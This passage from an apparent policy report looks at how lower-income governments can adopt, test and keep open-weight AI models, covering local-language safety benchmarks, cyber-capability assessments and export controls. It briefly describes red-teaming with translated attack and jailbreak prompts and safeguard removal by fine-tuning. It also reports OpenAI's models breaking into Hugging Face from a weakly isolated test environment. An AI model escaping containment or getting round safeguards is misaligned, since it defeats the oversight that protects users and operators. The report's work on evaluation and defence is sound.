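The ministry also takes over work that the API owner used to do. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse across all its customers and close accounts. With open weights, if someone finds a way around the safeguards, the ministry has to learn about it, find or make a fix, and test the fix on its adapted version. It may also have to do testing that the developer skipped. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 for extra safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

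The law may also hold the ministry or its contractor responsible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that under the EU's guidelines, a company becomes responsible as the provider of a general-purpose model only if it modifies the model significantly. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards usually takes too little computing to count as significant. But European product liability law can apply to whoever puts the modified model into use, so a firm with no duty to test its adapted model could still have to pay for the harm it causes.

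An API doesn't remove all of this work. Fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of closed models too, and the owner may know little about how those safeguards perform in Khmer. The ministry would still need to test the service in its own languages, and it could add its own filters and guard model. The API owner mainly provides a security team that covers the hours when the ministry's staff are off duty.

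For a ministry with one overworked engineer, that team is probably worth more than the freedom to change the weights, unless patients' records have to stay in the country. Open weights become more valuable once the ministry has two or three people who can repair a model, and clinicians with regular hours set aside to read its answers. The ministry can then correct a dangerous answer in Khmer that a foreign supplier might never fix.

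## Who can test models locally

Most countries have people who could test how well a model handles local languages and whether it gives ordinary users harmful answers. Few countries could test whether a model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, because that takes specialists and secure facilities. Recipient countries depend heavily on Britain and the United States for that kind of test.

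### What a sound test needs

A tester first has to decide what counts as harm, and a list written in California may not fit Nigeria. *AfriGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model for African languages, warns that ready-made categories of harm may not carry over to other languages and cultures. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), researchers adapted attack prompts from English collections to Nigeria, added new ones about harms specific to the country, and tested six models with these prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

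Even familiar categories can be hard to apply. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for African languages that was later expanded, asked models to label social-media posts as hateful, abusive or neutral. One post in Yoruba called Igbo people brainless. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled it abusive, and changed to hateful only after seeing five examples. Hateful is correct because the post insults a whole ethnic group, but native speakers often confuse the two labels as well.

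Native speakers also need to write or at least adapt the questions. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), AI Singapore's set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, drops instructions about capital letters because Thai, Tamil and Burmese scripts have none. One of its Filipino questions, which a translated American test would probably not include, describes a shop assistant who raises and lowers her eyebrows when a customer asks for a size. The model has to interpret this as a yes.

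Scoring can go wrong too. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request in Pidgin may give a useless reply, which a careless tester would count as safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* therefore includes a measure that separates incomprehension from real safety. Human raters assigned the scores, and the researchers measured how well the raters agreed.

Agreement between raters can look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians each rate 90% of a model's answers as safe, and their verdicts match on 90% of the answers. If each had rated 90% of the answers safe at random, their verdicts would still have matched on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two clinicians agreed on only a third of the answers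 that at least one of them called dangerous.

A test also needs enough questions. If clinicians read 300 answers and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of answers). If 5,000 nurses each ask one question a day, that could mean 50 dangerous answers a day.

### What a small country can run

Tests of language quality, everyday harms and dangerous abilities need different people and equipment.

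| | Language quality | Everyday harms | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Does the model understand Khmer and answer in it? | Does it give nurses a dangerous dose? | Could it help someone carry out a serious cyberattack? |
| People | Native speakers and linguists | Native speakers, clinicians, lawyers | Security or weapons specialists |
| Equipment | One chip for a few hours, if the model is small | The same | Isolated machines and restricted test material |
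| Use of a foreign result | Little, unless it covers the same language | Little | Considerable |
| Within a small country's reach? | Yes | Yes | Partly, or with partners |

A lack of computing power rarely prevents local testing. Susanto and colleagues needed about an hour on one Nvidia chip to run the original SEA-HELM tests once on a model with 7 to 9 billion weights, which would cost about $4 at November 2026 rental prices. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, took 32 chip-hours, or about $125.

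Even tests of dangerous abilities can be cheap to run once someone has built them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far a model gets in a simulated attack on a company network. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It is harder to find experts who can build a realistic network and to keep the model inside it.

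*Sovereign by necessity?* blames the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models on the test environment's weak isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. It argues that any organisation can practise containment without owning a leading model. That is true, but if OpenAI got containment wrong, a ministry should probably start with a less capable model and an experienced partner.

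Governments can use other countries' tests of a model's dangerous abilities. A model's hacking skill, for example, is much the same whoever downloads it, so the Lao government can use a British result, at least until someone fine-tunes the model. But British testers are unlikely to check the model's medical advice in Lao. A small country's first testers would therefore do more good working on everyday harms like this.

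### The tests that exist for Southeast Asia and Africa

SEA-HELM grew out of tests that AI Singapore released in 2023. The 2025 version covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It tested models on standard language tasks (such as translation), following instructions and holding a conversation, grammar, culture, and safety, though not every part covered all five languages. Paid native speakers, mostly students at local universities, translated and checked the questions.

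OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 68.9 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 68.3. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 39.7, and AI Singapore's adaptation of it scored 55.7. In Tamil, the adaptation raised the score from 13.4 to 47.7.

By September 2026 the tests also covered Malay and Burmese. AI Singapore now runs each model eight times, because a model can answer the same question differently. It also redraws the questions at random 2,000 times to estimate how much each score depends on which questions are drawn.

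The safety part began with a narrow task, recognising toxic posts in four languages. Susanto and colleagues describe a high score as "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. AI Singapore has since added questions about requests and answers that are inappropriate in the local culture. The table shows the scores that *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports for the larger of the two Nvidia models that AI Singapore adapted. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

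| Language | Overall score, before and after | Safety score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 → 31.4 | 0 → 10.2 |
| Filipino | 66.9 → 71.0 | 45.2 → 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 → 73.1 | 55.2 → 49.3 |
| Malay | 68.7 → 73.3 | 21.4 → 34.7 |
| Tamil | 21.8 → 56.4 | 0 → 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.6 → 68.7 | 30.4 → 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 → 70.4 | 47.4 → 47.5 |

The overall score rose in all seven languages, but the safety score fell in Filipino and Indonesian. A team that looked only at the overall score would have missed the drops. The published figures have no margins of error, so the small drop in Filipino may be due to chance. The safety questions test whether a model recognises harmful text, but a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. AI Singapore makes both the SEA-LION models and the tests that rank them, so the results would be more convincing if an independent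 team repeated them.

AfroBench covers 64 African languages with 22 datasets and 15 kinds of task, including translation, school maths and questions about a text. Ojo and colleagues ran it on 12 models, ten of them open-weight. GPT-4o averaged 59.6, and the best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, averaged 47.7. Older, smaller models fine-tuned for a single task averaged 70.4 on the tasks that had enough training data for them, while the best general model averaged 58.9 on those tasks.

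A smaller comparison of English with 14 African languages shows why good English results can mislead a buyer. Gemma 2 scored 80.6 in English, close to GPT-4o's 85.1, but only 43.5 in the African languages, where GPT-4o scored 66.0. A ministry that chose between them on English scores would have badly underestimated how much worse Gemma 2 was for users of those languages. Both models are old, and current ones probably do better.

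AfroBench can also show when an adaptation has helped less than its makers hoped. Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan organisation behind UlizaLlama, adapted Llama 3 to five African languages. The resulting model, AfroLlama, averaged 19.3 on AfroBench, while the original Llama 3 of the same size averaged 28.6. Most of the languages in that average were not among the five, so AfroLlama may still be the better model for Swahili or Hausa.

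AfroBench gives only a rough idea of a model's ability in many languages, because 60% of the languages it covers appear in fewer than five of its datasets. Its only safety task is recognising hate speech, in 15 languages. Ojo and colleagues could not tell whether the models had seen the test questions during training, because developers reveal so little about their data.

How much of this counts as local capacity is debatable. AfroBench had seven authors, all with posts at institutions in Canada or Britain, though five also belonged to Masakhane, the African research community. They know the languages and share their tests freely, but a health ministry in Kampala cannot easily ask them to check a new model at short notice.

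### Testing together

Tests with fixed questions miss harms that nobody thought to include. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias by questioning models freely. They tested SEA-LION, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Anthropic's Claude. The 54 people who took part in person were experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 others joined online.

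More than two-thirds of the successful attempts to draw out bias were in regional languages, and the rest were in English. This suggests that English testing misses a lot, but it doesn't show that the models were more biased in the regional languages. That would require knowing how many attempts people made in each language.

Governments have also tested models jointly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in November 2024 and later renamed. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers each tested the largest version of Llama 3.1 to see how much differences in method changed the results.

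Singapore led the second exercise, with testers from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Both people and AI models graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers recommended translations that fit the culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

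A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks.

A country with few specialists can contribute to this kind of work and learn from it. Kenya, for example, could supply Kiswahili speakers and later use the shared methods to test a model that its ministries want to buy. Public sources do not make clear whether its officials have done so.

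### Which governments have an institute

Kenya was the only lower- or middle-income country among the network's ten founding members, and it joined before it had a dedicated testing institute. In January 2025 India announced an AI Safety Institute that spreads its work across universities and other partners. The government had set aside about 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million) in 2024 for the safety part of its national AI programme. That was 0.2% of the programme's budget, and computing power got more than 200 times as much. Britain had put £100 million into the forerunner of AISI in 2023.

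It is hard to find evidence that any other lower- or middle-income country has a working government body that tests models. Staff numbers for India's institute are also hard to find. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues on their safety report, but these experts comment on drafts and do not test models.

A country can also keep this skill outside an institute. Biyela and colleagues describe how AI4Bharat, the laboratory in Madras, builds tests for Indian languages with limited data. Singapore's SEA-HELM uses Indian datasets for several of its Tamil tasks. For everyday harms, a small grant to a university group like AI4Bharat may achieve more than a new government agency with no linguists.

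### Kimi K3 and the foreign testers

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026. A week later, four days before the weights were due, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability. K3 scored 32% on a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

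The gap is harder to interpret for two reasons. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. K3's overall rating is also based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, because its hosting arrangements allowed only some of the tests.

A government in Nairobi or Hanoi considering K3 that week had little other information. The assessment showed that the model was less capable of attacks than the best closed ones, but it did not cover Kiswahili, Vietnamese or medical advice. The government also had to trust the testers. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of American AI technology, and had tested earlier models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. The British institute's involvement makes bias less likely, and a team with the right skills could repeat the public benchmark,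 but few recipient countries have such a team.

The July assessment also went out of date quickly. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, K3's successor matched a closed model from June in three new simulated attacks. AISI still estimates that open models are roughly 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, as it did in July, but the models that anyone can download have become more capable. A country that relied on the July assessment when it adopted K3.1 Pro in November would have underestimated the model.

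### Did open weights create this capacity?

The capacity to test models locally seems to come more from public money and organised groups of speakers than from open weights. Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for SEA-HELM, and AI Singapore released the first version while it was still training its own models from scratch. Canadian public funds, Microsoft, and credits from Google and OpenAI paid for AfroBench. Many of AfroBench's datasets came from African researchers who had been collecting text and labels since before Llama 2 was released.

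Researchers can also run both sets of tests through an API. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two closed models and another $1,200 on a service that hosts open ones. A well-funded team could have tested many models in local languages even if no developer had released any weights, though it would have had fewer to choose from.

Open weights make results easier to repeat, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. In 2025, SEA-HELM scored conversation by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with GPT-3.5's. Both GPT models are closed, and if OpenAI retired either one, nobody could repeat those scores exactly. An open-weight judge would avoid this problem. The network's first two exercises used only open-weight models, which let every country test the same fixed version.

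Local testing also keeps the questions private. A ministry that sends its test to an API shows the questions to the model's owner, who could train the next model on them. If the ministry runs the model on its own machine, it can reuse the questions for years and include details from real patients' cases.

Testers who have the weights can also study a model's internals, as a team at AISI does. Most ministries will never need this kind of research, but it may be the only way to find some faults that don't show up in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

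The clearest advantage of open weights is that testers don't need the owner's permission. Only the owner can switch off the safeguards around a closed model, as the owners of the American models did for the K3 comparison. Developers are more likely to do that for the British and American governments than for the African researchers who, Chege reported, met scepticism when they asked for access. Even AISI had to wait for K3's weights before it could test the model on the same basis as earlier open ones. A tester with less influence would gain more from having the weights than AISI does.

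## What happens if the next release is withheld

A country that has stored an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the supplier does. It has no guarantee of getting the next model, because a firm has to choose to release it and the firm's government has to allow the release. In 2026 the United States and China both claimed more control over who gets new models. Meta and Alibaba, whose models are among the most widely adapted, also moved towards keeping their best models closed.

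### June: two closed models disappear

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the reported trigger was that someone had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order also covered foreigners living in the US. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through large cloud companies also lost access, some in the middle of a task.

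Access came back in stages. A second letter on June 26 let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, the more specialised of the two models. Fable returned to international users on July 1 with tighter safeguards, less than three weeks after the first letter.

Legal commentators noted that the US had never enforced export controls against access to a running model. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held during the outage, reports that people abroad worried mainly about an American "kill switch" and much less about the dangerous abilities that prompted the order.

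None of this would have affected a health ministry running Qwen on its own server, which supports the claim that a downloaded copy is safe from recall. But a company that needed Fable's abilities could not have gotten them from a stored open-weight model, because those models were still months behind.

### July: Washington looks at Chinese weights

In July, reports that the US government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models prompted two public letters. The Little Tech Association wrote one on July 22 on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, not on whether its weights are public. It said that models controlled or run remotely by a company in a rival state might call for stricter rules in government systems, but public weights that an American firm hosts itself would not.

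Two days later a larger group, including Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, published the joint statement that Kostanyan's employer signed. The current text, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. The signatories now include OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

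Both letters were mainly about American companies' access to open models. An American ban would not bind a ministry in Hanoi, but it could make American sites remove Chinese weights and American clouds stop running them. Many recipients download models and rent chips through such companies. A ministry with its own copy and server would be much less exposed than one that had planned to download the weights when it needed them.

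### October: China proposes export controls

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The AI entries include core language-model technology, chip design, and AI that generates malicious code.

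The draft treats a controlled model more or less strictly depending on how people abroad access it. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation to Xinhua, the state news agency.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, a website or an app | No export licence |
| As a small version on their own devices | No export licence |
| From weights that are already public | No export licence |
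| From a new open release | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the developer applies |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a customer's machines abroad | Ordinary licence |

The draft exempts API access, which a supplier can end at any time, but requires an ordinary licence to install an unpublished controlled model on a customer's machines. Countries that install unpublished Chinese models on their own machines are therefore the most exposed. Kazakhstan may be one, since its national model reportedly builds on a proprietary Chinese model. Zhipu's "sovereign" packages would also need a licence if they contained restricted technology that was not already public.

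According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, the draft rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a ministry could not tell whether the rules would cover the successor to its current model.

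China also promised easier terms for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training and joint projects. The American exemptions in June similarly went to trusted partners. A country may have to give something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on cooperation with China to get American technology.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and no final list seems to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites the same state-linked account for the claim that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's new weights became available in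 the same period, and Moonshot released the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on November 4.

The proposal has not stopped the flow of open models, but it would give Beijing an easy way to stop it later, because officials could stop granting the licences automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

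In published answers to reporters, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that China would take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. This is reassuring for countries that can make do with older models.

### Firms that keep their best models

Companies can also withhold models without a government order. In the spring, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the new Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, internal tests had put the model's chemical and biological abilities above the company's "high risk" threshold. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez saw this as a warning to the many national projects built on Llama, and added that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen.

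Both companies continue to release weights. Meta now has an open version of Muse Spark, and in November Alibaba still had one of the twelve highest-ranked large open-weight models. A gradual retreat seems more likely than a sudden stop. A firm can sell access to its best model and give away an older or smaller one, which earns it goodwill without helping its rivals much. Recipients would keep getting new models, but these might trail the best closed ones by nine months or more, up from three.

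### How fast a stored model ages

A stored model works as well after three years as it did on the day its owner downloaded it. It loses value because other models get better and cheaper, and because the work it is used for changes.

The time lag is the easiest part to estimate. It starts at the roughly three months Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro and grows with each month that passes. The computing needed to train an equally good model halves about every eight months. The table combines both trends, assuming they continue.

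| Time since the last release | Lag behind the best closed model | Computing needed to train an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 100% |
| 1 year | 15 months | 35% |
| 2 years | 27 months | 13% |
| 3 years | 39 months | 4% |

The eight-month figure comes from 2024 research, and progress has probably been faster since then. The figure measures what a replacement would cost, not how useful the old model still is. The fall in cost also helps a country that has lost its supplier, because more developers could afford to train a replacement.

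How much a lag affects real work depends on how difficult the work is. In the July tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, about 60% of the 28.5 steps completed by the leading American models. Its lag was perhaps four to seven months. But Kimi completed the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A modest lag can therefore make a large difference on a task that fails if any step goes wrong.

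Longer lags matter much more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best one 18 months earlier. At that rate, the number doubles about every seven months. This growth can't continue forever because each test has a limited number of steps, but by early 2026 a security team still using its 2024 model would have fallen badly behind attackers who had upgraded.

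### When an old model is good enough

Many public services do not compete with anyone, so they lose little when better models appear elsewhere. According to the Stanford memo, the line between work that "good enough" AI can do and work that needs the best models is critical for national plans but often unresolved. The table gives rough judgements for a country that loses access to new releases. The ratings for routine security work follow *Sovereign by necessity?*.

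| Use | How long an old model might suffice | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' letters, translating forms | Many years | New kinds of letter, or a language it never handled well |
| Answering nurses from treatment guidelines | Several years | Guidelines that nobody updates |
| Routine security work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code | A year or two, with human checks | New methods of attack |
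| Writing software for sale abroad | Months | Competitors with better models |
| Finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software | Perhaps not even at first | Attackers with newer models |

The nurses' service would last so long because the ministry can use the model's language skills without relying on its medical knowledge. If the software supplies the current dosing table with each question, the model only has to read it correctly. A model that answers from memory would keep recommending a drug after doctors had stopped using it.

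Even an undemanding service needs maintenance. People can spend years practising ways around a public model's safeguards on their own copies, so the ministry's safety staff matter more once the developer stops publishing fixes.

A low-income country that runs a few public services on small models could probably tolerate a two-year freeze fairly well. A richer country with a large software industry would lose more, even though it could more easily afford a substitute.

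### Would every supplier stop?

*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that governments should treat the availability of any particular open model as a "policy variable" that politicians in a country that produces AI models can change. Because Washington could restrict Chinese weights as well as its own closed models, the paper recommends that governments store weights and keep the machines to run them instead of relying on a website or hosted service.

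If one developer withholds its next release, users have other suppliers of open models, including nine leading Chinese developers, several American firms and Mistral. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese companies as competing aggressively on price even as their models grow. A firm that closes its model loses users to its rivals, so firms would have trouble agreeing to close their models together.

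Today's rankings suggest how far a country would fall behind if it lost every Chinese supplier. In early December, Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days on Raschka's measure, so a country that switched from Kimi to Ergo would have fallen back about three months. For most public services, that would be a minor inconvenience at worst. The setback could be larger, because American firms release open models partly to compete with Chinese ones and might release fewer without that competition.

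The reply is weaker if governments are likely to act for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the US, China and France each have a 10% chance of blocking new open releases in a given year, for unrelated reasons. All three would do so in the same year only once in a thousand years. If there is also a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that frightens all three into blocking releases, a complete cut-off becomes about twenty times as likely.

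A serious attack with an open-weight model could be that kind of disaster. Fear of AI hacking reportedly prompted the American order in June, and the Chinese ministry cited it as a reason for the October draft. The two governments have also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, so they might respond jointly to an incident. A full cut-off still seems unlikely in any one year, but a country should not count nine Chinese developers as nine independent sources.

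### Keeping a copy that works

Storing the weights is the cheapest precaution. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, with each weight rounded to 4 bits, fits on one ordinary hard drive. The ministry should also keep the licence, the software that runs the model and a record for checking that nobody has altered the files. Someone then has to start the stored copy on a machine without an internet connection, because a missing piece of software could otherwise go unnoticed until the ministry needs the copy.

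Hardware is the main expense. Keeping 64 chips ready for Kimi costs millions of dollars a year, so a poorer country would do better to store the large model and keep a small one ready on a server or two. Nurses would still get help in an emergency, though from a less capable model. Chips also wear out, and if export controls blocked replacements, the country would eventually be unable to run the stored weights.

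Users of a closed model can also keep an open-weight model as a backup. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends having at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus one open-weight model that runs domestically. It also recommends that operators of critical systems practise switching between them. The United States, on which other countries depend, is taking much the same precaution. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told US national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

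Each extra supplier adds work, because the ministry has to test every model in every language it serves. For a team of two, one main model and one tested backup are probably more realistic than three models.

### Making the base model replaceable

A ministry that might have to change its base model should keep its reusable material outside the model. It should store treatment guidelines in a database, nurses' questions and answers in a file that any training program can read, and filters in separate software. It doesn't need to keep the adapter, because training a new one costs about a dollar of chip time.

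Testing takes longer because clinicians have to mark the new model's answers, and the team may then have to fix safeguards that behave differently in it.

The ministry can find out how dependent it is by changing models once a year as an exercise. If the switch takes three weeks, losing a supplier would set its work back three weeks, provided another suitable model exists. If the exercise fails because only the old base model can handle the local language, the ministry knows where to spend its next training budget. No published study seems to have measured how long such a switch takes in a small public agency.

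This precaution is worth the effort even if no government ever cuts off access, because the ministry will want to change models when a better or cheaper one comes out.

### Bargaining for access

Storage and good design protect a service, but they don't provide a better model than those already released. Governments that need one for jobs such as defending a power grid can try to negotiate access. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests agreements like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance warning and exceptions for allies.

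The Stanford memo casts doubt on such deals because many governments do not trust Washington to keep its promises. A country has a better chance if it controls something that suppliers want, such as minerals, cheap energy, local data or a large market. Even then, it may be able to threaten to withhold it only once before the suppliers find alternatives. India might get useful guarantees this way, but Laos would have much less to offer on its own.

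Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, European countries built their own system, Galileo, which they could afford together. A European AI model would need new money with every generation because, unlike a navigation system, it would fall months behind if its developer paused for a year.

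### Training a replacement together or alone

Pooled training makes more sense if the aim is to replace a lost model rather than match the newest one. Suppose the computing to train a leading model cost $500 million. If that cost halves every eight months, the computing for an equal model would cost about $63 million two years later, or roughly $6 million each for ten countries. This estimate excludes staff, data and failed runs, and the group would still need people who have experience with large training runs. The model would be about two years behind the leading ones, which is good enough for hospital letters but not for the power grid.

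The EU is planning four or five shared sites with about 100,000 chips each, though it will import the chips. In India, the Emirates financed a supercomputer that runs on American chips. Such projects could give a region a model that no single supplier could withhold, but the region would still depend on the chip makers.

Cooperation may be harder than the engineering. The Stanford memo considers a "third stack", a group of countries that would build on open models and varied hardware instead of relying on the US or China. According to the memo, this could work only if they agreed on common standards and bought together. Each member would be tempted to let the others pay, and the US government might offer some of them separate deals to keep the group from forming. A shared test suite for a few related languages would be an easier start, because it costs little and is useful even if the joint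 model is never built.

Training a model alone, from scratch, is poor insurance for most countries. A ministry that worries about losing Qwen can store a copy today for the price of a hard drive, while its own new model would probably be worse. South Korea and Japan have a stronger case for doing so because they have the engineers and could keep several teams practised in training models.

Countries that train their own models can also supply them to others. Chavez points out that if Meta and Alibaba released less, every new national model with public weights would matter more to teams that adapt such models. In January 2026, 26 of the 50 national model projects in the CNAS index had permissive licences, and 11 more had released weights with conditions such as a ban on commercial use. Most of the ones trained from scratch are small, but so are the models that Sunbird adapts in Kampala. If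 the next Qwen were not released, Sunbird could start from a Swiss or Korean model instead, provided it handled Ugandan languages tolerably.
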